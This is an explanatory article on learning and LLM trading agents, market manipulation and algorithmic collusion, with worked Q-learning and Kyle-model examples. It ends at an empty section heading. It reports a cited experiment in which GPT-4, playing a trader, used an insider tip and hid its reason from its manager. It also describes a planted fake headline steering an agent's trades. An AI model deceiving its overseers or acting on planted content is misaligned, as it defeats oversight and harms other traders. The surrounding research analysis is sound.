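# Autonomous AI agents in markets and games: manipulation, collusion and detection

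## Rule-based bots, autonomous agents, manipulation and collusion: the basics

Computer programs buy and sell shares, set prices in online shops, and play games against people and one another. For a long time, people wrote the rules these programs followed. Newer programs learn how to act by trial and error or leave the decision to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers call these newer programs autonomous agents because they act without a person approving each action. The degree of autonomy varies. One firm may let its agent trade all day within a budget, while another has an employee check every price.

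Economists and regulators worry mainly that an agent might manipulate a market, moving prices by misleading other traders, or that competing agents might collude, keeping prices high together. The agents' owners may not have asked for either, and an outsider who sees only orders and prices may struggle to tell what happened.

### How programs trade and set prices

Most trading in shares, options and futures now runs through a limit order book (Hasbrouck 2024, *Securities Trading*). A limit order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity at a stated price or better. An order with no match stays in the book until someone trades against it or its sender cancels it. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. Orders at better prices trade first, and among visible orders at the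 same price, the earliest usually trades first.

One of Hasbrouck's examples shows how an order moves a price. Buyers are bidding for 1,000 shares at $50.05 and 500 at $50.04. Someone sends an order to sell 1,200 shares for at least $50.04. The first 1,000 sell at $50.05 and the other 200 at $50.04, so the best bid is now a cent lower. Everyone else can see the order book change, and many will draw conclusions from it.

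A market maker stands ready to both buy and sell. Optiver's *Orders and the order book* defines its quote as a two-way order, consisting of a bid and an offer. The market maker earns the spread between them and loses money whenever the other trader is better informed. Economists often study this problem in a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. An informed trader hides orders among those of "noise" traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total. The more aggressively the informed trader buys, the more the price reveals about what that trader knows. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, whose programs react in tiny fractions of a second, had taken over market making on most venues, according to Aldridge (2026) in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*.

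Shop pricing needs simpler software. A program reads rivals' prices and the seller's own sales, then posts a new price, perhaps many times a day.

### Three kinds of program

A rule-based bot follows rules that its authors wrote in advance. A kettle seller's bot might check the lowest rival price every hour and charge one cent less, but never less than $30. The result can still surprise its owner (two such bots will undercut each other until both charge $30), but anyone who reads the code can see why it happened.

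A learning agent starts with a list of permitted actions and a reward, usually profit, and finds a strategy from the rewards that its actions bring. What is new about such programs, Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues, is that they do not follow the instructions of the people who deploy them. Much of the research uses one simple method, Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. Each entry, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of all the future profit that follows from taking action a in state s. After every outcome the program revises one entry. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, give the rule as:

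new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + δ × the best Q available in the next state]

Here α is the learning rate, the weight the program gives its latest experience relative to everything before it. At 0 the program never learns, and at 1 it discards everything except its last try. The discount factor δ sets how much a future round's profit counts relative to this round's.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory market small enough to work through by hand. Two firms with no costs each pick a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty buyers, who will pay at most 4, go to the cheaper firm or split evenly if the prices match. If both firms charge 4, each earns 120 a round, which is worth 2,400 if it continues forever and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Suppose a pricing program's table also values undercutting to 3 at 2,400.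 The program tries it, takes all sixty buyers and earns 180. The rival then charges 1 for a round before returning to 4, so the program's position after undercutting is worth only 2,310. With a learning rate of 0.1, the table's new value for undercutting is 0.9 × 2,400 + 0.1 × (180 + 0.95 × 2,310), or about 2,397. Undercutting earned more that round but now ranks slightly below staying at 4, and more tries would lower its value towards 2,374.5. The program has learned that retaliation makes undercutting less profitable, although none of its code refers to retaliation.

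A Q-learning program has to explore, because it can discover a better price only by trying prices that look no better than its current one. In the most common scheme, the program usually picks the action with the highest entry in its table, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Exploring costs money, and learning is slow because each round updates only one entry. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Programs that learn alongside each other have no general guarantee of settling, because the best strategy for each keeps changing as its rivals learn. Normann and colleagues trained their program in simulation and froze it before it met any people, and they think that firms often do much the same.

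An LLM agent is a language model with some software around it. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) divides it into perception (news, prices, charts), memory, reasoning and execution. The model acts through tools, which are functions it can call to do things like look up a price or place an order. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, describes an invented case. On Day 1, a doctored headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent stores a note that the outlook for the chipmaker NVIDIA is good. The agent buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5. On Day 9 the position is losing money and somebody has to find out why, but no rule told the agent to buy after an upgrade, and the headline that led to the purchases is eight days old.

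### What the newer kinds change

| | Rule-based bot | Learning agent | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the strategy? | Its programmers | Trial and error, on a reward that people picked | The model, from its training, its instructions and what it reads |
| Is the logic written down? | Yes, in code | Only as numbers | No; the agent gives reasons, which may not be the real ones |
| Same input, same action? | Yes, unless its authors built in chance | Yes, once learning and exploration stop | Often, but not reliably |
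| Does hidden state persist? | Little beyond positions and settings | The learned values | Notes and memories that shape later orders |
| Can it read and write messages? | Only in formats its authors provided | Usually it sees just prices and profits | Yes, in ordinary language |
| Do many firms run copies? | Where they share a software supplier | Where they share a supplier or a training method | Easily, since one vendor's model can serve many firms |

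Financial regulation developed around programs like those in the left-hand column. Investment firms in the European Union must test trading algorithms before use, monitor them and keep records. American supervisors have long expected banks to have independent staff validate their models. Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions behind these regimes and argue that LLM agents violate all of them.

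Supervisors assume that the logic behind a decision is written down and can be inspected. An LLM agent instead explains its decision in prose, and the reason it gives may not be why it acted. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, GPT-4, playing a trader under pressure, used an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager.

They also assume that a system's state consists of the firm's positions and cash, which staff reconcile daily. But LLM agents also keep their own state in memory. The note about NVIDIA appears in no ledger, and a false note can keep influencing orders without triggering any risk control.

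They also assume that a validated version, given the same inputs, does the same thing until the firm makes a controlled change. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, tested this by running agents repeatedly on the same invented compliance and data-repair cases and counting the cases where every run reached the same decision. With vendor-hosted models, all three runs agreed on 64 to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the task. With smaller models on local machines, all eight runs agreed on 84 to 100%. Eight runs are a harder test than three, because an agent that gives its usual answer nine times in ten will be unanimous 73% of the time over three runs but only 43% over eight. However, the local models ran with randomness turned down, and some of the hosted ones did not. Runs that reach the same decision can also differ in the actions they take. One agent quarantined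 a record with a negative trade price in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one.

Outside finance, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had six models do 19 office tasks ten times each. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 across repeated runs and the inputs to those tools scored 0.69. Most of the variation in inputs was harmless, such as different wording in a search, but in a call that places an order, the inputs are the price and the quantity. Both studies used models that are now a year or more old, and newer ones may be steadier. Even so, a vendor can update a hosted model after the firm has validated it, which can change how the model behaves.

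Learning agents don't fit neatly into one column. A frozen Q-table passes the repeatability test. An auditor can print it out and see that the program charges 1 after a rival cuts its price, but can't tell from the printout whether this is a punishment or an accident of training.

The last two rows of the table concern groups of agents more than single ones. An agent that reads ordinary language can take in a rival's message or a planted headline that a price-matching bot would never see. Copies of an agent matter because they tend to act alike. Ren and colleagues report a simulated market in which LLM traders with similar prompts behaved in correlated ways. The problem predates LLMs. Normann and colleagues cite the economist Joseph Harrington's argument that a common intermediary frequently supplies competing firms with their pricing algorithms.

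All of these distinctions are blurry. People still choose the reward, the permitted actions and the budget, and in Calvano and colleagues' study they also set how much the programs explored. Many older trading systems put a machine-learned forecast inside a hand-written rule, such as "buy if the model predicts a rise". Some LLM agents do the reverse and write trading signals as formulas, which a person can read and an ordinary program can apply. Normann and colleagues point out that a firm could have hand-coded the strategy their program learned, which was to cooperate, punish a cut for one round, and then forgive. Companies that sell repricing software to online merchants also differ in how they label their algorithms, and 27% call them self-learning, according to a study that Normann and colleagues cite.

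Games also have both rule-based and learning agents. A scripted guard walks a fixed route and attacks when the player comes into view, and players soon learn to walk round behind it. The programs that mastered Go, chess and Atari video games learned by playing, and Calvano and colleagues note that Q-learning shares its basic architecture with them. In games with three or more players, the difference affects how collusion can arise. Scripted opponents gang up on the leader only if a designer programs them to, whereas learning agents might come to spare one another because doing so increased their own rewards.

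### Manipulation and aggressive trading

Market manipulation means trading, or spreading information, to mislead others about supply, demand or price. Spoofing is the form most closely tied to the order book. Suppose the best bid is $50.05 and a trader wants to sell for more. The trader enters several large buy orders at $50.04, intending to cancel them. Others see what looks like a crowd of buyers and raise their bids. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the buy orders.

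In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator buys an asset, drives up its price and sells to the people who followed. The classic method is to spread false news, but heavy buying can be enough. Goldstein describes a version in which traders respond to a real rise in an asset's value by pushing the price well above that value, then sell at the expense of momentum traders, who buy because the price has been rising. In wash trading, the same owner is both buyer and seller, which adds to the recorded volume and makes a neglected asset look popular.

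Aggressive trading also moves prices. The seller of 1,200 shares in Hasbrouck's example pushed the bid down by a cent, but nobody would call that manipulation. The seller wanted to sell, and bore the cost of the price move by getting less for the last 200 shares. Cancelling orders is not suspicious in itself either. Hasbrouck plots the bid for a large US index fund over a second and a half, and it changes repeatedly. Market makers have to withdraw their quotes when news makes them stale, or faster traders will trade against them at the outdated prices. Hiding one's plans is also normal, and many exchanges accept orders that do not show in the book. Spoofing differs from the informed trading in Kyle's model because a spoofer invents a false reason to buy rather than concealing a true one.

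For people, intention separates the two. Intention is a poor test for a learning agent, whose table may rank "post large buy orders, sell, cancel" highly only because the sequence was profitable. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites earlier work for the points that such agents may discover manipulation purely by maximising reward and that market abuse rules developed around human intent and accountability. A partial test is to ask where the profit comes from: would the orders still be worth placing if no other trader reacted to them? The seller of 1,200 shares passes this test, while the spoofer's buy orders fail it. The test will not settle every case, but it applies to programs as well as people.

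### Collusion, parallel behaviour and herding

Two sellers on a website both list the same kettle at $40, up from $30 a month ago. This could have happened in at least four ways.

The sellers may have agreed on it, by phone or through messages between their programs. That is explicit collusion.

The two sellers may never have communicated. Each would like to cut its price to $39 and take the other's customers, but expects the rival to respond with a deeper cut that would cost it more than the extra sales bring in, so both keep their prices up. This is tacit collusion, and the expected response that sustains it is called enforcement.

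Or the factory may have raised its wholesale price by $10, and each seller passed the increase on without considering how the other would react. Economists call it parallel behaviour when firms act alike because they face the same conditions. Two copies of one pricing model working from the same data could also produce it.

Finally, one seller may have raised the price and the other copied it, thinking the first had heard something about demand. This is herding, which means following others in the belief that they know more. Traders herd when they set their own information aside and buy because others are buying. Two agents that run on the same model and independently make the same trade are not herding, since neither has watched the other.

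The listings look identical in all four cases. If one seller cuts its price to $35, a colluding rival retaliates, and the price later climbs back to $40. A rival that was only passing on its costs does whatever suits its own profit at that moment. The herder lowers its price too, because it treats the cut as new information. These responses are easy to confuse because ordinary competitors often match price cuts. A response points to enforcement when it is harsher than the rival's short-run profit would call for and stops once the cheating stops.

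Researchers judge how high a price is by comparing it with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, where no player gains by changing only its own action. The cartel benchmark is the outcome that maximizes the players' joint profit. In Normann and colleagues' small market, prices of 0, 1 and 2 are all single-round Nash equilibria, and the cartel price is 4.

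Calvano and colleagues stress that a price above the competitive benchmark does not prove collusion. They cite 2008 simulations by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs restricted output and so raised prices. Some of those programs had no memory of past actions and gave no weight to the future, so they could neither punish rivals nor be deterred by punishment, yet they restricted output even more. They seem to have failed to learn their own best move rather than formed a cartel. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) repeats two terms for this distinction. Collusion is "genuine" when reward and punishment keep the price high, and "spurious" when the programs have merely failed to find a profitable undercut.

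Researchers disagree about whether spurious collusion matters. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop programs that optimise so badly, which would leave competition authorities with little to worry about. Goldstein, who found both kinds of collusion in simulated financial markets and calls the spurious kind "artificial stupidity", thinks regulators should attend to both because they do similar damage to the market. Customers paying the higher prices would probably agree with Goldstein for as long as the bad programs stay in use.

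In those financial markets, traders collude by holding back their trades rather than by setting a high price. When several traders share some information about an asset and each trades on it aggressively, the price soon reveals the information and their profits shrink. A cartel would trade less aggressively and earn more for longer. This harms everyone else by making the market less liquid and prices less informative.

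Some critics reject the word "collusion" itself. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects that to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a hint of wrongdoing, while Goldstein and two co-authors apply the term to programs that, by the researchers' own account, had no agreement, communication or intent. This is fair as a point about everyday English, and no simulation can support the hint of wrongdoing. But economists use the word for a mechanism that can keep prices high, and they add "tacit" to show that there was no agreement.

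## Theory: when holding back pays without an agreement

Tacit collusion works only between firms that keep meeting, because a firm that will never see its rival again has no retaliation to fear. George Stigler argued in 1964 that fear of retaliation could let a cartel police itself, and James Friedman gave a precise version of the idea in 1971. As Green and Porter outline it in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), firms hold back until someone seems to have cheated, then compete permanently. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

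### The arithmetic of cheating

A firm earns a profit of C per round while everyone holds back, D in the round when it cheats, and N per round once everyone competes. The discount factor δ is again the weight of next round's profit relative to this round's.

Holding back forever is worth C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

Cheating now is worth D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to

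δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The numerator is what a firm gains in the round when it cheats, and the denominator is how far its profit then falls. Rivals have reason to carry out the threat, because once every firm expects competition, competing is each firm's best reply.

The Kyle market gives these letters numbers. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a version in which two informed traders learn an asset's value v before each round, measured from its average. Each orders β × v, where β is the trader's intensity. The noise traders' combined order is random, and both it and v have a standard deviation of 1. The market maker sets the price at λ times the total order, so λ measures how far each unit ordered moves the price. A trader earns (v − price) on each unit. The noise averages out to zero and v² averages 1, so the first trader's expected profit is

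β₁ × [1 − λ(β₁ + β₂)]

When the traders compete, the first trader's best reply to a rival's intensity β₂ is (1 − λβ₂) / 2λ. If both reply this way, each trades with intensity 1 / 3λ. A market maker who breaks even against them sets λ at 0.471, which makes each trader's intensity 0.71.

With λ fixed at 0.471, a cartel maximizes joint profit at a combined intensity of 1/(2λ), or 1.06, so each member trades 0.53. A member who cheats would trade 0.80, the best reply to a partner trading 0.53.

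| | First trader's intensity | Second trader's intensity | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Both hold back | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| First trader cheats | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

The cartel survives if δ is at least (0.298 − 0.265) / (0.298 − 0.236), which is 9/17 before rounding, or about 0.53. With three traders the threshold rises to 0.57. Under the cartel, other investors lose money and also learn less from the price, which on average moves only half of the way to the asset's true value, compared with two thirds under competition.

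A threshold of 0.53 is easy to meet, since a trader fails it only by valuing next round's dollar at less than 53 cents. Traders less patient than that could still sustain part of the cartel. With a δ of 0.25, the same condition allows them to trade about 0.63 each and earn 0.256.

The fixed price rule somewhat overstates the gain from colluding. A market maker who kept λ at 0.471 while the traders held back would lose money, and would presumably notice. If the market maker re-estimates λ as the traders change their behaviour, a cartel does best by trading 0.50 each, which earns each trader 0.25. The gain from colluding then falls from 12.5% to about 6%.

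### When a bad price may be bad luck

The analysis so far assumes that each trader can see what the other did. In an anonymous market, traders see only prices, which greatly changes the result.

In the example, both traders know v and can work out the total order from the price. When v is one unit from its average, a trader who cheats adds 0.27 to that total. The noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1, so the extra order is hard to detect. Suppose for simplicity that v is always one unit above or below its average, and that both traders go back to competing for good once the total exceeds what they expected by more than 1. Noise alone pushes the total past this threshold in 16% of rounds, so a cartel in which neither trader cheats lasts about six rounds. Cheating raises that chance to only 23%. With a δ of 0.95, a trader who cheats once gains 0.033 immediately and loses about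 0.010 in expected future profit. No other threshold would deter cheating at that δ.

Green and Porter showed that collusion can survive when firms can't see each other's output. The firms in their model choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also moves with random demand. They hold back while the price stays above an agreed trigger. When it drops below, they compete for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to holding back. Each firm weighs the profit from producing slightly more against the slightly higher risk of setting off a price war. A cartel has to choose its outputs so that the two balance, which may mean giving up some of the monopoly profit.

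In the model, price wars break out even though no firm ever cheats. The firms know that a low price can only mean low demand, but they start a price war anyway, because if they let low prices pass, none of them would have a reason to hold back. An authority that sees an industry's prices collapse every so often therefore can't infer that its cartels keep failing. In Friedman's version, the threat of punishment deters cheating, so no one ever observes a punishment, and price records alone may not distinguish the cartel from ordinary competition.

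Fast reactions can make collusion impossible, even though they give a cheat less time to profit before the others respond. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) proves that two firms cannot collude at all if noisy information arrives continuously without sudden jumps, the firms can react to it very quickly, and the signal reflects only their total output and not who produced what. A firm that reconsiders every minute has to judge its rival on one minute of noisy data, and it starts so many price wars by mistake that they cancel the gains from colluding. Judging a longer record would work better, but firms that can act in the meantime will not wait. In one of the paper's examples, collusion fails even though it is easy to tell from the price whether the firms are colluding.

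One example is the cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an amino acid. Its members began with a target price, which failed. At a dinner in Chicago, the European executives blamed the American firm ADM for low prices. ADM was in fact overproducing, but its representative replied that one could point a lot of fingers. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. This information was slower but less noisy, so the cartel could now tell who was cheating.

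An online seller can see which rival has cut its price, but traders in an anonymous order book cannot see who placed which order, so they are closer to the lysine producers before the monthly figures. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), the study behind Goldstein's account of the two kinds of collusion, analyses a repeated Kyle-type market with several informed traders. Price-trigger collusion requires prices to reveal enough for the traders to monitor each other, and informed orders to move prices so little that there is profit left to protect. Dou and colleagues prove that these two conditions cannot hold together when noise trading is heavy or when prices stay close to the asset's expected value. Prices in the standard Kyle market do stay close to expected value, so the threshold of 9/17 applies only to traders who can see each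 other's orders.

### Why people struggle and programs might not

Even when holding back pays, the firms have to settle on the same arrangement. The two traders could each choose 0.53, 0.63 or countless other levels of restraint, and they also need to agree on what counts as cheating and how long to punish it. Green and Porter acknowledged in a footnote that firms might arrive tacitly at the scheme they modelled, but thought it more natural to assume an explicit agreement, because the scheme is complex and needs close coordination. According to Dou and colleagues, experimental economists have extensively documented that communication is important to human collusion, and sometimes necessary for it.

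Programs may change some of these premises, including how quickly sellers can react. A pricing program can respond to a price cut within minutes, which leaves the seller who made it little time to profit, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result limits this advantage to markets with clear signals. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested this with people in a laboratory market and found that the ability to react quickly stopped helping collusion once prices were noisy.

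Learning agents may be more patient than human traders, but this probably matters less than it seems to. An agent's discount factor is a setting, and Tran and Yu's forward-looking learners use 0.9 to 0.95, while a human trader may be focused on this year's bonus. A threshold of 0.53 is low enough to suggest that impatience seldom stopped people from colluding.

Commitment could matter more, because a manager who has threatened a price war may lose the nerve to start one, whereas a program that has stopped learning will cut its price whenever its table ranks that action highest, even if the cut is ruinous. Using identical copies of a program helps with coordination, because they apply the same rules for what counts as cheating and when to stop punishing it, without communicating. Dou and colleagues, who gave all their simulated traders the same algorithm and settings, call this sameness instrumental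 to collusion but not necessary.

Programs could also make collusion harder. A grim trigger threatens a return to competition, and that threat is weaker if pricing software already makes ordinary competition more profitable. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) examines how software could raise profits under competition.

### High prices without punishment

In Brown and MacKay's model, the faster firm makes no threats. Two shops with no costs sell similar products, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. A shop's best reply to a rival's price p is therefore (1 + p) / 2. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 1 and earn a profit of 1.

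Now suppose the second shop has software that reprices instantly, while the first can change its price only once a week. The first shop knows that the second will respond to any price p by charging (1 + p) / 2, so it has little reason to undercut. Its profit becomes p × (1.5 − 0.5p), which is highest at a price of 1.50. The second shop then charges 1.25. The first shop earns 1.125 and the second about 1.56, so both earn more than before, although each is only maximizing its own profit.

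If both shops have fast software and can commit to a pricing rule for a while, they can reach the cartel price. Suppose each programs its software to charge 1 + p/3, where p is the other's price. Both prices settle at 1.50, the cartel level, and neither shop gains by changing its rule if the other keeps its own. When one shop cuts its price by 30 cents, the other cuts by 10, which is less than the 15-cent cut that would be its best short-run reply. An investigator looking for retaliation would therefore find none. However, Brown and MacKay show that simple rules like this can support almost any pair of prices, including low ones. They expect high prices mainly because sensible rules move a shop's price in the same direction as its rival's, and because simulated firms that adjust their rules tend to reach them.

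*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) gets a similar outcome without the perfect knowledge of the market that these shops have, using programs with very little knowledge of their game. Two Q-learning programs each have $2 and can keep it or put it into a shared pot, which grows by 80% and is then split evenly. If both contribute, each ends up with $3.60. If both keep their money, each has $2. If only one contributes, it gets $1.80 and the other has $3.80. Keeping the money always pays 20 cents more, whatever the other program does, so the competitive benchmark is for both to keep it.

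The programs have no memory of past rounds, so they can't retaliate, yet they can spend most of their time contributing. While both contribute, each occasionally tries keeping, earns $3.80 and raises its estimate of what keeping is worth. Eventually one program switches to keeping, which makes contributing a poor choice for the other, and it switches too. Keeping now earns $2, and the estimate for keeping falls quickly because both programs keep in almost every round. They rarely contribute, so the estimate for contributing hardly moves and still reflects the rounds when both contributed. The programs therefore go back to contributing, and the cycle starts again. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs explore independently, but each one's payoffs depend on what the other does, so their errors become correlated.

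Coupling is possible only if the programs act at random in less than a certain share of rounds. When the pot grows by a factor g, this limit is 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is two thirds of rounds for a pot that grows by 80% and about 18% for one that grows by 20%. Above the limit, both programs always end up keeping their money. Below it, the outcome depends on their starting estimates, and programs that do couple contribute at least half of the time.

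The proof uses a smoothed, continuous-time version of learning and assumes that both programs start with the same estimates and explore equally often. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses numerical simulations to study programs that explore at different rates. Coupling disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example by working out what the action it didn't take would have earned.

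Noise can bias learning in financial markets too. Suppose a program places a large order and loses money because of what the noise traders did. It lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and may never try one again. If it makes a lucky profit instead, it keeps placing large orders until the luck averages out, which corrects the estimate. Large orders have more variable profits than small ones, so programs are more likely to abandon them and end up holding back even without a threat of retaliation from rivals. Dou and colleagues prove that their market always has an equilibrium in which all the traders undervalue aggressive trading in this way, even where price triggers can't work.

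*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models cooperation without an agreement that requires neither misjudgment nor a fast rival. A market maker decides how far each trade moves the price, and a market taker decides how much to trade. Both hold shares and try to increase the value of their portfolios at the current market price. Suppose the maker holds 40 shares and the taker 60, and their trading pushes the price up by $1. On paper, the maker gains $40 and the taker $60. The paper splits these gains into a shared part, $50 each, and a competitive part, $10 that the taker wins and the maker loses. The shared part outweighs the competitive part. The paper proves that a broad class of learning rules leads the two players to strategies that keep pushing the price above the level that outside news would justify.

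In a prediction market, every bet on an outcome has a matching bet against it, so traders' combined holding is zero and they have no shared gain from a higher price. Foscari and colleagues therefore predict no overpricing there, which researchers can test. They don't expect real prices to rise without limit, and their model omits forces that would restrain them. Its two players represent the whole market, so there is no outside investor to sell as the price rises. The incentive to hold back also depends on rewarding agents for paper gains.

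### What the models leave open

We can't predict from this what a given pair of learning agents will do. In the Kyle market with visible orders and a δ of 0.95, trading any fixed amount from the cartel's 0.53 up to 0.71 forever is an equilibrium. Agents at an equilibrium would stay there, but Q-learning programs aren't guaranteed to reach one. Failing to reach the single-round Nash equilibrium is not in itself evidence of collusion, because realistic market models rarely settle there, as *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) points out.

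The explanations predict different responses to changing conditions. Making traders less patient should break up a cartel that relies on punishment, but the discount factor, which measures patience, doesn't appear in Banchio and Mantegazza's limit on exploration. The predictions about noise differ more sharply. More noise should make traders compete harder if they hold back because they would otherwise face retaliation, but trade even less if they hold back because bad luck has led their programs to avoid large orders.

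## Simulations of reinforcement learners: collusion in pricing and trading

An outsider can rarely tell whether agents in a real market hold back from competing because they would face retaliation or because they learned badly. Researchers can test this in a simulation by making the agents less patient, adding noise, erasing part of their memory or forcing one of them to cheat, and they can run the same market a thousand times.

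### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Most later work builds on or attacks an experiment by Calvano and colleagues. In its main version, two Q-learning programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Each buyer takes one product or neither, and the share who choose the first is

exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) / [1 + exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) + exp((2 − p₂) / 0.25)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. The 2 is the products' quality, the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing, and 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers. If it were close to zero, nearly everyone would switch to whichever product was slightly cheaper. Economists call this logit demand and have fitted it to many industries.

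Each seller earns 0.223 a round at the competitive price of 1.47 and 0.337 at the cartel price of 1.92.

The programs start with none of this information. Each sets one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the cartel price, and its only input is the two prices from the previous round. Those two prices can combine in 225 ways, and each program's table has an entry for every possible response to each combination, or 3,375 in total. At first the programs set prices at random, then the share of random choices steadily falls. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, 14% of choices are still random after half a million rounds.

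A session ends once neither program has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Sessions lasted between about 400,000 rounds and several million. The average for settings in the middle of the range was 850,000 rounds, or 97 years at one price change an hour.

To score the outcome, Calvano and colleagues place the sellers' profit between the two benchmarks:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

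A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Over 1,000 sessions the average gain was 0.85, so each seller earned about 0.32 a round, or 44% more than under competition. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In 28% of the sessions both programs settled on the same price, in 37% they settled on different prices, and in the rest the prices cycled, usually over two rounds.

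To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. They report that its rival punished the cut by lowering its own price for a limited time, after which both programs gradually returned to their old prices.

They also held each program's final strategy fixed and calculated the best possible reply to it. In half of the sessions, each program was already playing the best reply to the other. On average, a program earned only 0.2% less than it could have, so a firm that switched to a cleverer program at that point would have gained almost nothing. The programs did somewhat worse in rare situations, where they had had little practice.

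The programs colluded less when they gave future profits less weight, as theory predicts. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16. Most of that could come from the spacing of the 15 prices, because the lowest available price above the competitive one already gives a gain of about 0.12. When the researchers lowered the discount factor further, the gain rose slightly. They suspect that a low discount factor gives recent experience too much weight and so disrupts learning. If so, some of the extra profit at the lowest discount factors comes from poor learning rather than collusion.

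### Traders who see only the price

Dou and colleagues gave Q-learning programs the harder job of colluding in a financial market, where they never see each other's orders.

In each round the programs trade a new asset that expires at the end of the round, like an option on its last day. Its value averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. As in the Kyle market, speculators (here two) know the value in advance, and noise traders order at random. Dou and colleagues add a group of investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above. The market maker aims to price the asset accurately but also to avoid holding much of it. In the main runs the second aim dominates, and the price moves by about 0.002 for each unit that the speculators and noise traders order. The market maker doesn't know how the other investors behave, so it estimates this from the last 10,000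 rounds.

Suppose the asset is worth 2, one more than average. Each speculator would buy about 167 units under competition and 125 in a cartel. The programs choose among 15 order sizes spanning slightly more than this range. Before choosing, each program receives the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, the last two of which together show whether the last price moved unusually far.

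Dou and colleagues use the same profit measure as Calvano and colleagues, but the same score represents a different percentage gain in profit in each study. A cartel in the pricing experiment earns 51% more than competing sellers would, while a cartel of these speculators earns only 12.5% more. With little noise, the speculators scored about 0.75, so they earned about 10% more than under competition.

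In these runs, the noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the speculators' orders were more than a hundred units, so the price depended almost entirely on what the speculators had done. In nearly all sessions the programs learned a price-trigger strategy, although neither had any information about who else was trading.

The programs learn this behavior in stages. While both choose at random, large orders appear most profitable, so both begin by trading aggressively. Profits are low when both do this, so their profit estimates for large orders fall, including in rounds that follow a modest price move. Their estimates for small orders hardly change because they rarely place any. Eventually, the estimates for large orders after a modest price move fall below those for small orders, and both programs switch to small orders in those rounds. This keeps the next price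 move modest, so both place small orders again, and their estimates for small orders rise because the pattern is profitable. After a big price move, large orders still have the highest estimates, so the programs place them. This works as a punishment, although each program has learned only which order size is most profitable after each kind of price move.

Dou and colleagues checked this by adding an extra order to those of the noise traders. An order 0.25% the size of a speculator's drew no response. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all drew responses of about equal strength, as one would expect from a trigger. Both speculators traded aggressively in the next round and somewhat less so in the one after. Neither had cheated, so these were the mistaken price wars of Green and Porter's model. The researchers then forced one speculator to place a larger order. That speculator profited for one round,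 then both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the speculators could no longer see the last price, their score fell to zero.

This is good evidence that punishment sustained the collusion in these runs. However, in later forced deviation tests, other Q-learners showed punishment in pricing but hardly any in trading.

With a thousand times more noise, the speculators earned about as much as before but no longer punished each other. When the researchers made one speculator trade more, the other didn't change its behavior, even though the first had profited at its expense. Making the programs less patient, by lowering their discount factor, reduced the score at low noise but made little difference at high noise. The programs colluded least at noise levels between these two, and Goldstein describes this middle range as free of collusion.

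Punishment also disappeared when few investors ignored news, no matter how low the noise was. The market maker then concentrates on setting accurate prices, as in the standard Kyle market, where Dou and colleagues had proved that price triggers can't sustain collusion. The programs still earned more than they would have by competing, but only because of the same learning error that operates at high noise.

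### How bad luck teaches restraint

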